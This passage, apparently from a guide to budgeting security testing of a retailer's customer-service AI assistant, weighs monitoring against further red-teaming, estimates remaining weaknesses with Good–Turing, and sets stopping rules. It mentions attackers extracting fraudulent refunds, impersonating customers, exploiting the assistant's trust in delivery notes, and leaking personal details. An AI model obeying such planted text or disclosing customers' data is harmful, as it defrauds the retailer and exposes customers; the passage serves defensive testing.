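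Money can also be better spent on monitoring than on another test. The attacker in the earlier example, with a 1% chance of success on each attempt and a 5% chance of being blocked after each failure, succeeded 16.8% of the time. If testing leads to a repair that halves his chance per attempt, his overall success rate falls to 9.1%. If the retailer instead pays someone to investigate suspicious messages, and this raises the chance of a block to 20%, his success rate falls to 4.8%. These numbers are invented, and measuring the real chance of a block takes some testing.

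Limits and monitoring leave two problems unsolved. A refund cap does not help a customer whose valid claim fails because a stranger wrote to the help desk in her name. The assistant also has to read personal details to do its job, and it may reveal them before a monitor can react. The retailer should fix the refund code first, then devote more of its testing to these two problems.

### When further testing stops paying

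The testers can use a round's results to estimate what more of the same testing would find. Suppose 60 attempts succeed, and three weaknesses account for only one success each. Using a standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, the testers can calculate that the next success has about a 3/60, or 5%, chance of revealing a new kind of weakness. They should therefore expect about one new weakness in the next 20 successes, which would cost about $1,500 at the same rate of spending.

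Spending $1,500 to find another weakness is worthwhile if a typical one would let fraudsters take $20,000 before anyone noticed. It isn't if new limits have reduced the likely loss to $1,000, unless the weakness could also expose customers' details. The estimate applies only to the same testers using the same methods on an unchanged system. A different specialist may still find weaknesses after these testers stop finding new ones, so the retailer should change testers before concluding that few remain.

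This method cannot be used when a round has no successes. In that case, the retailer can stop once the upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than the limit it set beforehand and it is willing to accept the remaining gaps in the coverage table.

Another round is also poor value until the retailer fixes what the last one found. If the assistant still trusts delivery notes, the testers will spend part of the next $4,500 rediscovering the same weakness. The retailer should pay for the repair first, then spend a few dollars rerunning the 31 old attacks to see whether it worked.
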